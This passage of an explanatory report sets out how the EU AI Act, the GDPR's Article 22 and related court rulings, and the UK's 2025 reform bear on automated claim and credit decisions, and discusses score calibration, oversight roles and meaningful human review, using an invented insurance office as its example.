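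- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk.

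These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and the Council agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act leaves the choice of metrics to the provider. A provider could declare an accuracy of 94% and an AUROC of 0.85 without testing calibration. Article 9 comes closest to addressing thresholds by requiring providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand, but it doesn't require outputs with a confidence score of 0.9 to be correct nine times in ten.

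Calibration testing arguably follows from the other duties. If a system shows a loan officer "probability of default: 0.10", the officer cannot interpret this correctly without knowing whether about 10% of such applicants default. On this reading, a provider whose system displays probabilities must say how well they match outcomes, but would have no such duty if the system displayed only "refer to an officer".

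### When producing a score is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it covers all three components because it does not distinguish between techniques. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

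The earlier cost calculation suggested that the office could refuse claims with a fraud score above 0.94 without investigating. Under Article 22, the office would need one of the exceptions to do this, even if it saved money, and would have to offer a human review to anyone who asked.

Companies might try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

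The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would face a gap in protection, because the lender responsible for the decision could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would not be responsible for the decision.

Suppose the invented office buys its fraud scores from a vendor, and its investigators refuse 95 of every 100 claims that score about 0.95. The investigators may be following the score blindly, or they may be investigating carefully with a well-calibrated score, so that about 95 of the 100 claims really are fraudulent. The rate of agreement is the same in both cases. The office needs to know whether the investigators clear the five honest claimants, and it can find out only by having someone else decide a sample of the same claims without seeing the score.

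In February 2025, the court ruled in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which procedure and principles the company had actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but providing a complex formula would not, because most people could not understand it. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

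The office can easily give such an explanation for a refusal based on a date, by saying that the policy would have covered the pipe if it had burst on or after May 1. For a fraud score, the office could run the model again with one fact changed, and it should use the recalibrated score. In the earlier decision record, correction lowered the raw score from 0.81 to 0.08, so a claimant who saw only the 0.81 would misunderstand how the office had judged the claim.

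Neither judgment requires a score to be calibrated before it is used. A recital to the GDPR calls for "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" and for steps to minimize errors. This supports testing scores against outcomes, but recitals help courts interpret the binding articles and create no duty by themselves.

### The UK after the 2025 reform

The UK kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D have applied since February 2026. They let organizations automate most decisions that significantly affect people without relying on one of the old exceptions. But organizations must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

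Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health information. These could affect the invented office more than it expects, since a claimant might mention in a letter that damp from the burst pipe has made a child's asthma worse. If the office relies even partly on that information to refuse the claim automatically, it generally needs explicit consent or a specific legal ground.

Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. In guidance issued before the reform, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said that reviewers must actively check a recommendation, have the authority and competence to reject it, and weigh all the available information, including facts the system did not use.

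The handler in the earlier example might not meet this standard. The handler corrected the date of loss and the rules engine ran again, but the engine alone decided that the policy did not apply, and the office refused the claim. To be meaningfully involved in the refusal, the handler would also have to read the policy and be free to conclude that the rule was wrong.

Under the ICO's guidance on AI, organizations should also mark predictions in their records as statistically informed guesses, so that nobody later mistakes them for facts. An office that enters "date of loss: 3 May" in a claimant's file should therefore note that software read the date and state how reliable such readings are.

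### Does any of these texts require calibrated confidence?

None of them does. They differ more in which components they reach than in what they ask of a score.

| Text | Rules engine | Classical model | Language model | What it asks about scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Excluded | Covered | Excluded | Compare outputs with outcomes; recalibration is one possible remedy; not enforceable |
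| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Possible, especially if it can act | Mostly left to the guidance above | Covered | Suggests considerations for examiners; sets no requirements |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Excluded if people wrote all the rules | Covered | Covered | Declare accuracy and its metrics; the provider chooses the metrics |
| GDPR Article 22 | Covered | Covered | Covered | No measure of performance |
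| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Covered | Covered | Covered | No measure of performance |

A legal duty to calibrate would have several advantages. A threshold based on costs works only with calibrated scores, and a handler will read "90%" as a probability. A supervisor could check compliance from scores and correctness labels, without access to the model, so the duty would not favour any technique. It would also put pressure on developers, who seldom report calibration for new models.

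The objections concern what the law would require. If it limited ECE, the office could comply by giving every date the same score. It could also comply while many of its automated dates were wrong because, as shown earlier, a low average error can hide a large error among the highest scores.

A general duty would also apply where calibration has no clear meaning, as with free-text summaries and rules engines. If the law required a confidence score for every output, developers of rules engines would log 1.0 each time, and organizations with a better safeguard, such as a full human check of every refusal, would have to spend money on a number they don't use. Any method written into law could quickly become outdated, which is the reason the US agencies gave for leaving generative AI out of their guidance.

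These objections count against a universal duty or a fixed numerical limit, but much less against a duty that depends on how an organization uses scores. If an organization shows people a number as a probability, or uses one to decide which cases skip human review, it should have to test that number on a recent random sample and report the results by score, with the number of cases. It could produce the score by any method, but this duty would prevent the worst abuse, which is using an untested figure that looks like a probability. An organization that does not use scores in these ways would only have to audit the error rate of its automated decisions.

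### Who sets, checks and stops

An office has to assign the oversight work whatever the law requires. The Federal Reserve's guidance warns about conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them, but leaves the structure to each bank. The table shows one workable way to divide the work in the invented office.

| Duty | Who | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | Claims manager | Records the assumed costs, including harm to claimants |
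| Validate the scores | Analyst who did not build or buy the model | Draws the test sample and can block the launch |
| Watch for drift | Named member of the operations team, with a deputy | Sees every audit result and alarm |
| Keep the rules current | Policy specialist or lawyer | Receives all appeal rulings and changes in the law |
| Stop automation | Supervisor on duty | Needs nobody's permission |
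| Restart automation | Claims manager and validator together | Requires a new test on letters not used for the repair |
| Check that all this happens | Internal audit | Does not repeat the validation |

The manager should set the threshold because it depends on costs, which a developer has no special knowledge of. But a manager might count only the office's own costs. With an error cost of €400 and a review cost of €12, the threshold was 0.97. If a wrong date also costs the claimant €600 on average, the error cost is €1,000 and the threshold rises to 1 − 12/1,000 = 0.988. The manager should record whose losses the error cost includes, and the validator should be able to question it. It also helps if the manager's bonus doesn't depend on the share of letters that the office automates.

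A vendor's test cannot replace the validator's, because the vendor has not seen the office's letters. The Federal Reserve's guidance applies the same principles to purchased models, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The guidance does not cover language models, but its reasoning applies equally to them. The office can test a closed model's dates and scores without seeing inside it, and its contract should require the provider to give notice before changing the model.

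Stopping should be easier than restarting because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose the office automates 500 letters a day with an error rate of 1.8%. The errors cost €3,600 a day, and reviewing all the letters would cost €6,000, so an unnecessary stop wastes €2,400 a day. If the error rate has risen to 10%, the errors cost €20,000 a day, so failing to stop wastes €14,000. If $p$ is the probability that the problem is real, stopping is cheaper when

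$$14{,}000\,p > 2{,}400\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.15.$$

The supervisor should therefore stop automation even if the alarm is probably false. This calculation assumes that handlers catch the errors and have time for the extra letters, but if they don't, the letters should wait.

Information also has to reach someone who can act on it. When the department lost appeals over Robodebt, it corrected the individual debts but not the averaging rule. In the invented office, the policy specialist would receive such rulings and could ask the supervisor to suspend the rule the same day.

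### What makes human review real

A person's approval adds little if they nearly always agree without looking. Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders have begun to worry about this, because staff who check models that are usually right become bored and miss the errors. The experiments on reviewers described earlier support this concern.

Time is the easiest condition to check. Suppose an office has 500 letters a day to review and a proper check takes four minutes. It needs about 33 hours of work a day, or five handlers working seven hours each. If it employs only two, each letter gets about 100 seconds. That is too short for a proper check, so human review would be nominal whatever authority the handlers have.

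The correction rate gives a second check. In the earlier reliability table, 151 of the 1,000 letters that went to handlers had wrong dates. If handlers changed only 20 dates, they could have caught at most 13% of the errors. A higher rate is less conclusive because some of the changes may be mistakes. The office therefore still needs the two checks recommended earlier: a second handler's audit of reviewed letters, and a few letters with known errors.

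Handlers also need to be free to disagree with the system. If overruling it requires a written justification and accepting its output takes one click, busy handlers will accept. The office could ask for a one-line reason in both cases, such as "letter gives 28 April as the day the pipe burst". Handlers will also stop disagreeing if their manager judges them by letters per hour or questions only the decisions that depart from the system's output.

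When a claimant asks for human intervention, a different person should decide the claim using the original letter, the policy and anything the claimant has added. That person needs the power to pay the claim. If they can only correct the date and rerun the rules engine, the claimant whose policy the engine misstates will get the same refusal again.
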